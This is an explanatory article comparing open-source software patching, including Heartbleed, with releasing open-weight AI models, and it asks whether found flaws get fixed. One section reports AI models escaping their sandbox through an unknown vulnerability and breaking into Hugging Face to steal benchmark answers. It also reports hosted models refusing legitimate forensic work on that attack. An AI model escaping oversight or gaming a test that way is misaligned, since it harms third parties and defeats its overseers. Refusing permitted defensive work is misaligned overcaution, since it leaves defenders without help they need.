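# Dangerous capabilities versus software vulnerabilities: when does open scrutiny of AI models lead to a fix?

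## How software flaws are fixed and what it means to release a model's weights

Open-source software lets anyone read, copy and change its source code, the text that programmers write. Its supporters have long made the "many-eyes" argument that this openness makes software safer, because more people find its flaws and the maintainers then fix them for everyone. AI developers such as Meta and DeepSeek now release models in a partly similar way, by letting anyone download the numbers that make up a trained model. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the argument applies to these models, partly over how repairs reach copies already in use and partly because they use the word "flaw" for quite different things in a model.

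### The many-eyes argument

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which the American programmer Eric Raymond first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997 and published as a book in 1999. Raymond (1997) contrasted two ways of making software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in seclusion and releases new versions rarely, after long private testing. The "bazaar" was how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux, a free operating system. Torvalds published new versions constantly, in the early days sometimes more than one a day, and took corrections from anyone who sent them. Raymond summarized the lesson as Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious.

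Raymond's proposed mechanism is variety among users. Each user stresses a program in a different way and brings different tools to it, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. The work is also easy to divide. Bug hunters have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to one another, so each extra person adds little overhead.

Torvalds objected to an early wording of Linus's law, which said that every problem would be transparent to somebody. He pointed out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the harder part. Raymond accepted the correction and replied that both steps tend to happen fast. The many-eyes argument therefore depends on openness bringing more people to find flaws, and on those flaws then getting fixed for everyone. Either can fail without the other, since code can be public while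 hardly anyone reads it, and a fix can exist for years without reaching every machine that needs it. Linus's law ends when somebody sees the fix, so it does not cover getting that fix to copies already running elsewhere.

Raymond was writing about bugs of every kind, most of which only annoy people. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not want. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and each owner of a copy must install it. News of a vulnerability helps attackers as well as owners, so security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and tell the public only once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, set its deadline at 90 days when it started in 2014.

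### Heartbleed, from release to repair

A vulnerability from that same year shows how a flaw is repaired from start to finish. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between computers, and a large share of websites used it for HTTPS. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end of a connection is still there. The computer sends a short piece of data and a number stating the data's length, and the other machine sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single word, state a length of about 64,000 characters, and receive the word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords, or the private key with which a site proves its identity. The patch made OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length exceeded that of its contents.

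One of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the faulty code and missed the error. The code entered the public repository on the last day of 2011 and was released on 14 March 2012, and the flaw stayed in OpenSSL for two years. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's core team on 1 April. The next day a Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found it, they decided to publish, and they released the patched version on 7 April, six days after Google's report. The disclosure was not well coordinated. Some Linux distributors had less than a day's warning, while others, along with the network equipment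 makers Cisco and Juniper, had none.

Heartbleed took two years to find in OpenSSL, which over a billion devices depended on and almost nobody worked on. Walden (2020), *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, reports that before Heartbleed, the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and close to 1,500 unresolved issues. Afterwards, a Linux Foundation fund paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, donations paid for two more developers, and many outside contributors joined. Vulnerability reports rose from an average of four a year to about thirty. Of the 91 vulnerabilities found between 2014 and 2016, 86 were in code that predated Heartbleed's disclosure. Anyone could have read that code earlier, but these flaws were found only after the project got more money and attention. Walden concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities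 may only mean that nobody is looking very hard.

Once the patch was available, the best-run sites installed it very quickly. Nobody had surveyed the use of the heartbeat feature beforehand, so Durumeric and colleagues could only estimate that between 24 and 55 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular were at risk. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable. A scan 22 hours after the announcement found five of those still vulnerable, and within 48 hours every site in the top 500 had been patched. That speed mattered because the first attack the researchers detected came less than 22 hours after the announcement. They found no attempts in their traffic records from before 7 April, though these covered only four networks and certain months.

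Among lower-ranked sites, patching slowed and then nearly stopped. Two days after disclosure, about 2.0 million HTTPS servers were still vulnerable. Among the HTTPS sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5 per cent on 9 April to 3.1 per cent on 4 June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. Over half of the vulnerable machines found in a late April scan were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, many of which their owners probably could not patch. In an experiment covering the rest, the researchers emailed half of the responsible network operators at once and the other half nine days later. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the operators they had warned had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 per cent of those they had not. Only 17 operators answered a follow-up survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. They usually explained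 that they did not control the vulnerable machines or had overlooked them.

A site whose private key might have leaked also needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that confirms the key belongs to the site, because a stolen key still worked after the patch. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73 per cent had patched a month later, but only 10 per cent had replaced their certificates. One in seven of those replacements reused the old key, which gave no protection.

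Many machines stay vulnerable for years after a fix is available, though it is hard to measure how many because different scans count different things. The firm Errata Security found about 600,000 vulnerable systems when Heartbleed became public, half that a month later, and 309,197 after two months. SecurityWeek reported that there was practically no progress in the second month. It later wrote that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed 238,000 in November 2015 and 199,594 in January 2017. Kopriva (2020), in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, got 204,878 from Shodan, more than twice what Shodan itself had reported the year before. These figures are too rough to show a trend after 2015, but they put the number of machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed years after the fix at roughly 100,000 to 200,000.

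This still happens. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) surveyed medical-imaging servers that anyone can reach over the internet and found about 700 running software with a vulnerability from 2022. The researchers warned the operators, as others had done with Heartbleed in 2014, but this time the warnings made only a modest difference.

### What it means to release a model's weights

The AI model behind a chatbot is also a file that people can copy, but the file consists mostly of weights and contains no instructions that a programmer wrote line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn an input into an output. The developer sets them during training by running enormous numbers of examples through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time. The larger of the two models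 that OpenAI released for download in August 2025 has nearly 120 billion parameters.

Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and code. Without the data, users have only a limited ability to understand or reduce a model's vulnerabilities, according to *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, a post by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

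The holder of a downloaded copy, who decides whether to update it, avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. Researchers can examine the weights directly. Anyone with some skill can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), for instance to improve its command of a minority language. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't monitor what people do with copies on their own machines. Release is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but this doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

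The developer of a closed model changes the model, or a filter around it, on its own servers. Requests then go to the new version, and users don't have to install anything. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights and recommend them. Each holder of the old weights then decides whether to download the new ones, much as each server owner decided whether to install the new OpenSSL. A product built on the old weights has their flaws too, and if the company behind it fine-tuned those weights, it will probably have to repeat that work on the new ones.

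Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. OpenSSL's programmers knew which lines were wrong and added a check there. A model seldom has a corresponding place to edit, so developers usually train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, then test whether its behaviour has changed.

### Three things people call a flaw

Bengio and colleagues define a vulnerability as any weakness in a system that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm. This broad definition covers both the missing length check in OpenSSL and a chatbot whose safeguards a clever prompt can bypass. For models, it helps to distinguish defects, weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

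A model has a defect when it does something its user does not want. For example, a lawyer might ask for a draft court filing and get one that cites a case that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, which means presenting false information as fact. Both the lawyer and the developer want it fixed.

A safeguard is anything added to a model or its service to stop misuse. It may be training that leads the model to refuse certain requests, a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, or monitoring of how people use the service. A safeguard is weak if users can get the model to do what it was trained to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb but give the instructions when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. This is called a jailbreak, and it produces the result the user wanted but not the one the developer wanted.

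A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it. A capability is dangerous if it would seriously help someone trying to cause harm. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities in source code will find them for a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network. This is not a malfunction, and the developer may have trained the model for this skill because the people who maintain the hospital's software can use it to find and patch the same vulnerabilities. Google, for example, built its Big Sleep agent to help security researchers find unknown vulnerabilities.

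CISA similarly divides the harms from AI models by whether the deployer, the person or organisation running the model, intends them. For example, a deployer who uses a model to carry out a cyberattack intends the harm, whereas a power company would want to remove a security hole in a model it runs.

A single incident can involve more than one of these. In the bomb example, the disguised request gets past the refusal, but the instructions come from what the model learned in training. Training the model to recognise requests dressed up as fiction repairs the safeguard, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.

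## The case that open scrutiny makes models safer, as it did software

Supporters of open-weight models think the many-eyes argument applies to AI much as it does to Linux. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies and investors made that case to US policymakers in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The version Nvidia published had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the French AI developer Mistral, the security firm CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face and Nvidia itself, which sells chips for training and running AI models.

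The number of signatories soon grew, to 235 by 2 August according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and to more than 270 the next day according to Microsoft. The later signatories include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. OpenAI and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, so their signatures show support for allowing open weights but do not commit them to releasing their own. Anthropic is not on the list, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. Willison, an independent software developer, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a US ban or limit on open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

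The letter is mostly about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data, but it also argues that openness makes AI safer. It opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories think it proved that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They expect the same of AI, because open weights would let a broad community of researchers and developers examine how a model behaves, find its vulnerabilities, and build and improve safeguards.

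The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories do not explain in the letter how a fix would reach those copies. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, which a ban would take away.

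### Earlier versions of the argument

People were comparing AI models with software vulnerabilities well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, and held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a computer security term that also goes by "coordinated disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics then used ideas from computer security to argue for faster and fuller release.

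One of those critics was Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that both writes fake news articles and detects them. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers gave three reasons for releasing it. First, Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage, since a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. Second, a serious adversary could easily build something better, because the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train. Third, defenders needed it. Computer security researchers study the attacks an adversary might use, and Grover was the best available example of a fake news generator. It was also the best detector, telling its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy and flagging 96 per cent of GPT-2's articles as fake without any training on them.

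Zellers rejected letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, arguing that this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. The team released the smaller models openly, but at first gave the largest model's weights only to research teams that applied, more than 30 in all. Zellers called this vetting slow and one-sided, and asked the field to agree on common rules that would discourage people from releasing attacks before defences exist.

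Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released its own text generator later that year, he accepted that people could misuse it but argued that this was a reason for openness. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he compared the work to information security research, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

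Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that holding back GPT-2 was futile. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues reported training a model the same size as OpenAI's largest, with similar results on most tests, for about $50,000 in cloud computing. They concluded that a great many interested parties could do the same. This is an early form of the marginal-risk argument, which judges a release by what it adds to what attackers could already do. Their experiment slightly overstates how easy replication was, because they adapted code that Zellers's team had published for Grover. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publishing a software vulnerability for only about a month, whereas OpenAI was delaying for several months.

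The analogy is weak here because a month's delay gives a program's maintainers time to write a patch, whereas GPT-2 had no patch to wait for. Writing plausible text was what OpenAI had built it to do. Zellers, Socher and the Brown students expected release to help people build detectors, not to lead to a version of these models that could no longer write fake news. Detectors reduce the harm from a capability but leave the model unchanged. They also have limits. When Grover's developers used the detector to screen out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch until the developers had trained the detector on many new examples.

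Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known recent version of the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published in July 2024 with the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Technology companies once invested heavily in their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, but open-source Linux eventually overtook them, and Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way. On safety, he separated unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad health advice, from intentional harm by someone misusing a model. He applied the many-eyes argument to unintentional harm, writing that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them. For intentional harm, he relied on a balance of power, arguing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to hold back smaller bad actors.

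Meta has not followed this policy consistently. *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, was closed. In August Meta released a family of small open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

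### How openness could make a model safer

The 2026 letter combines several arguments about safety in two paragraphs, and only some of them involve anyone repairing a model.

The argument closest to Raymond's is that an open model will have more testers. The developer of a closed model can refuse testers' requests or close their accounts, but people with the weights can run as many tests as their computers allow, examine the model's internal calculations and see how it behaves after fine-tuning. These testers also vary, as Raymond's users did, so a pharmacist might notice a wrong dose that the developer's own testers missed. Openness also helps with repair, because a hospital that finds a defect can fine-tune its own copy without waiting for the developer.

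The signatories therefore describe many teams finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But the hospital has fixed the problem only for itself unless it publishes the new weights or training examples and others who have the model adopt them. The signatories give no example of outsiders finding a flaw in an open-weight model and a fix then reaching its other users.

Openness also allows independent checks on what developers claim. The signatories point out that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a developer announces that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, and the weights are public, another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model, and a third can check that laboratory's work. With a closed model, the developer may have changed the model or its filters between the two tests. Even if the checks don't lead to a fix, a buyer who learns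 that a model is unreliable can choose another, and a regulator can base its rules on measured harms.

A safeguard, like a software library, also needs to be built only once. If a university develops a good filter for medical misinformation and publishes it, every clinic that runs an open-weight model can add it. This works well for people who want the safeguard but does much less against deliberate misuse, since someone who has downloaded a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to install a filter that blocks them.

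The signatories also worry that a few closed models create single points of failure. If many organisations depend on the same service, one breach, fault or government order can affect them all. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards on cyberattacks. The government issued the order because a safeguard was weak, and could do so only because Anthropic controlled access to the models. If Fable had been an open-weight model, its users would not have risked suddenly losing service, but the jailbreak would have stayed available to anyone with a copy.

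Finally, the signatories argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. This argument has little to do with scrutiny, because a security team could use an open model to detect attacks, simulate them and respond even if nobody ever looked inside it. The argument depends on open models being nearly as capable as the closed ones that attackers may be using. Of the letter's claims about safety, this one has the clearest recent example, from an attack on one of the signatories two weeks before the letter came out.

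### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models, was attacked from 9 to 13 July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then stole credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts.

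The attacker was an AI agent working without human direction, and it had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Most had failed, and the investigators had to work out which had succeeded. They wanted an AI model to help, which meant giving it large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The safeguards on these hosted models could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

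The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents built on GLM-5.2 went through the full log, reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials recorded in the log outside the company.

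At this point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they found a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to install software packages, and exploited it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

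Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Willison added that Fable had refused even to proofread the article. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, and nobody has compared GLM-5.2's work with what human analysts would have done alone. Still, Hugging Face needed a model that could read malicious code. The hosted models it tried refused much of the work, and an open-weight model did it.

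The incident also gives some support to the signatories' warning about closed models, since the models involved were closed and run by their developer, and they caused serious harm to another company. For five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public did not know which models were responsible. OpenAI states that its security team noticed the unusual activity internally, but Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that the company did not realise its models were behind the attack until after Hugging Face's announcement. Opening the weights of finished models would not have prevented this, because the prototype was never meant for release. OpenAI has since asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved, and this kind of independent scrutiny does not require publishing weights.

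The intrusion is much weaker evidence that finding a dangerous capability leads to a fix. Nobody at Hugging Face was looking for flaws in GLM-5.2, and nobody fixed any. The company closed the two weaknesses in its upload software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI reported the Artifactory vulnerability to the program's maker, JFrog, which confirmed the fix. These were all repairs to ordinary software and accounts, and OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the models' skill at breaking into computers. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which a developer cannot do to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

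GLM-5.2 will process malicious code, which also makes it useful to attackers. Willison notes that recent Chinese open-weight models appear to lack the restrictions that frustrated Hugging Face, and that anyone could probably remove any they do have by fine-tuning. Hugging Face thought at the time that the attacker might have used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

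Another possible remedy, besides open weights, was for a developer to give a closed model's abilities only to defenders it had vetted. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, through which security teams can apply to use its models for defensive work. Hugging Face got this access only after the attack. A company in the programme must also get approval in advance, may have to send sensitive logs to an outside provider, and can lose access if the provider changes its mind. Delangue complained to Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack can't risk a tool refusing the work or their account being flagged. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

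## The case that a dangerous capability is not a bug

People who reject the comparison with software mostly accept that an open model will have more testers, who will find more flaws, but they doubt that a fix will then reach everyone. Almost every user of a program wants its bugs removed, whereas attackers want to keep a model's dangerous capabilities and can do so once the developer has released the weights.

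### When publication helps defenders

This line of argument goes back to the dispute over GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at the University of Oxford, thought that OpenAI's critics had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether they held for AI. They proposed a framework for judging whether publishing research would help attackers more than defenders. The framework covers deliberate misuse but not other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so research that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing.

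How much attackers gain from published research depends partly on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Their gain also depends on their ability to understand and use what they read. Some attackers never look at research papers, and others understand a paper but lack the money or skills to act on it. Even research on defence can help attackers, since they can learn from a detector's design what an attack must do to evade it.

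Defenders vary in the same ways. They may already know about a problem and so learn nothing from a warning, or they may be unable to use what they learn. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a remedy after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. An effective remedy is more likely if the weakness is superficial and not part of the system's basic design. It spreads quickly when one organisation can apply it for everybody, as the owner of a website can, and slowly when millions of people must each act.

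Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this as a reason to publish, because everyone in a field could say it. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the vulnerability completely. Many programs download updates automatically, and a fix to a website takes effect immediately. Attackers would probably have found many vulnerabilities anyway, since there is a constant supply of them and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication therefore helps defenders a lot and attackers little, provided the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

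A weakness in door locks was much harder to fix. Offices, hotels and apartment buildings often use systems in which one master key opens every door. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. Building managers would have had to change the locks building by building and give up a useful feature. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a clash of cultures, because Blaze came from computer security, where people are used to publishing weaknesses.

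Their most extreme example is uranium enrichment. A centrifuge design helps a country build a nuclear weapon but does not help its neighbors build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the lock problem because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits, not because models are hard to repair. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. A detector might catch some fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

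Shevlane and Dafoe were therefore asking whether defenders could fix the target of an attack, while later writers have asked whether anyone can fix the model. These questions are separate because a model can keep a dangerous capability but do little harm if the targets are well protected. Most arguments against comparing dangerous capabilities to software vulnerabilities are about fixing the model.

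### The attackers who gain most

Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the published knowledge but not capable enough to have discovered it themselves. The size of the zone depends on what is published. A ready-made program that exploits a software vulnerability extends the zone to people with hardly any skill, while a scientific insight that only a handful of people could have had extends it to very capable attackers.

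A model's weights matter most to people who could run the model but could not afford to train it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released that year, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Renting the chips to run it cost about $4 an hour.

This weakens the argument that holding back a model is futile because others can build it. The Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 were new to language models, but most people who might want to flood a website with fake reviews have neither their skill nor their budget. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point about disinformation. Some governments may well employ researchers who can build their own text generators, but judging a release only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers would be a mistake.

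The cost of running the largest models has also become a real obstacle for attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. But an attacker may not need to run a model for long. Seger and colleagues point out that a few answers could be enough if one reveals a critical vulnerability in a power grid or a bank.

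### Why a model is harder to repair

If testers find a flaw in an open model, someone then has to make a repair. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, compare open-source software with language models at their most open, where the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. The researchers, who work at ETH Zurich, list four differences:

- **Interpretability:** people can read source code, but nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights.
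- **Patching:** a small edit fixes most software vulnerabilities, but there is no reliable equivalent for models.
- **Reproducibility:** outsiders can rebuild a program from its source code and check the result, but they cannot do this with a model.
- **Who suffers:** a software vulnerability usually endangers whoever runs the software, while a weakness in a model may endanger people who have never used it.

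The first difficulty is finding the cause. Programmers try to keep code simple enough for others to review, and even then bugs can go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed did. A tester can see that a model gives a dangerous answer but cannot tell why from the weights, and the training data is too large for anyone to inspect closely. The same opacity makes sabotage harder, because it is difficult to predict what a change to the data will do.

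The cheap ways to repair a model are fine-tuning and "unlearning", which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge. Zingg and colleagues consider both unreliable and report that such training sometimes only hides the weakness better. They think the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch, which costs too much to do after each discovery. Even retraining may not guarantee safe answers, because a model can combine harmless material into something harmful.

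Outsiders also have trouble checking a repair. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile a program's published source code and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed version. Repeating a model's training is expensive, and because training involves some randomness, the same data and code will almost certainly produce different weights. If a developer announces that it has retrained a model without any papers on dangerous viruses, outsiders can test how the new model behaves and search any training data the developer publishes, but they cannot confirm that the weights came from that data. Researchers have developed methods for verifying training, but so far these work only for small models or cost too much.

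Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, contrast this with how companies contribute to Linux. The chipmakers Intel and AMD write the code that makes Linux run on their chips and send it to the main project, where it benefits everyone who uses the same hardware. Someone who has only a model's weights can adjust their own copy, but cannot go back to the data that caused a flaw and train a better model. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, the cause may be a large amount of formal Nigerian English in its training data, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the data.

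People who build products on an open-weight model may have to ask its developer to deal with a serious flaw, much as they would with a closed model. This removes part of what made open-source software safer, since Raymond expected that whoever understood a bug could also fix it.

Publishing the data would help with diagnosis, but repair would still be expensive. A university that traced a flaw to certain documents would need to pay for another training run, and few organisations can afford one for a leading model. Nobel and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the data private may improve security, since it limits what attackers can do with a model as well as what other outsiders can do.

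### Who wants the update

Seger and colleagues argue that even if the developer makes a good repair and publishes new weights, people who have the old weights have less reason to update than users of ordinary software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it and leaves the program as useful as before, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Their example is an artist who uses an image generator to make nude pictures. If the next version no longer makes them, the artist has a reason to keep the old one. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has a much stronger reason to do so.

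The same incentive can make people less likely to report flaws. Raymond's users reported bugs because they wanted them fixed. Seger and colleagues point out that people who value what an update would remove may prefer not to tell anyone about the problem. So some people examining an open model will find a dangerous capability and not report it.

Zingg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who gets hurt. The owner of a vulnerable server is usually among the victims of an attack, and so has a reason to install the patch. The software's maker can also send the owner warnings, or make the program refuse to run until it is updated. Each patched server is one fewer for attackers to break into. If someone uses a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, however, the victims may never have used the model, so they have no copy to update. The attacker won't install the new version,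 and the victims are no safer if other people do.

Suppose a vulnerability affects 100,000 computer systems and 90 per cent of their owners install the patch. That leaves 10,000 systems open to attack. Now suppose there are 100,000 copies of a model with a dangerous capability, attackers hold 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent of the honest holders install an update that removes the capability. The capability remains in 9,900 of the honest holders' 99,000 copies and in all 1,000 of the attackers' copies, which makes 10,900 in total. The table shows the results of this hypothetical example at other rates of adoption.

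| Share of owners or honest holders who update | Systems still open to attack | Honest holders' old model copies | Attackers' old model copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

More generally, if there are *N* copies, attackers hold *k* of them, and a share *a* of honest holders update, then (*N* − *k*)(1 − *a*) + *k* old copies remain. Even if every honest holder updates, *k* old copies are left.

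At 90 per cent adoption, 10,000 systems remain unpatched and 10,900 old copies of the model remain. Each unpatched system is a possible victim, so patching it makes its owner safer. The 9,900 old copies held by honest users are mostly harmless, since a hospital that forgets to update its model will not use it to build a weapon. Almost all the danger comes from the attackers' 1,000 copies, which the update does not affect. An attacker who kept an old version of OpenSSL, by contrast, would only have left their own server exposed.

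The number can also grow past 1,000, because attackers can copy the file for one another and newcomers may find an old version online long after the developer has stopped offering it. The true number is hard to find out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracking where open-weight models go and how people use them among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

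### Copies that nobody can recall

Reluctant holders would matter less if developers could replace old copies themselves, as they can with closed models. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version on its own servers. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a release it could not have undone in the same way. At the time of the comparison, that model was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

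Developers of open-weight models acknowledge this too. Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI states that updates to such models work only if the people who build on the models adopt them, which is not guaranteed. This is significant because Z.ai benefits from the popularity of open weights. Tse and colleagues also describe independent scrutiny as a main benefit of open weights, and they see no contradiction. More people can find and report a flaw even if nobody can make every holder install the fix.

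Bengio and colleagues also worry that the risks of irreversible releases can accumulate. A developer may judge a release acceptable because it adds little to what attackers can already do. If many developers make the same decision about slightly better models, the total increase may be large, and nobody can withdraw the earlier releases once this becomes clear. Because the risks also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share an interest in managing.

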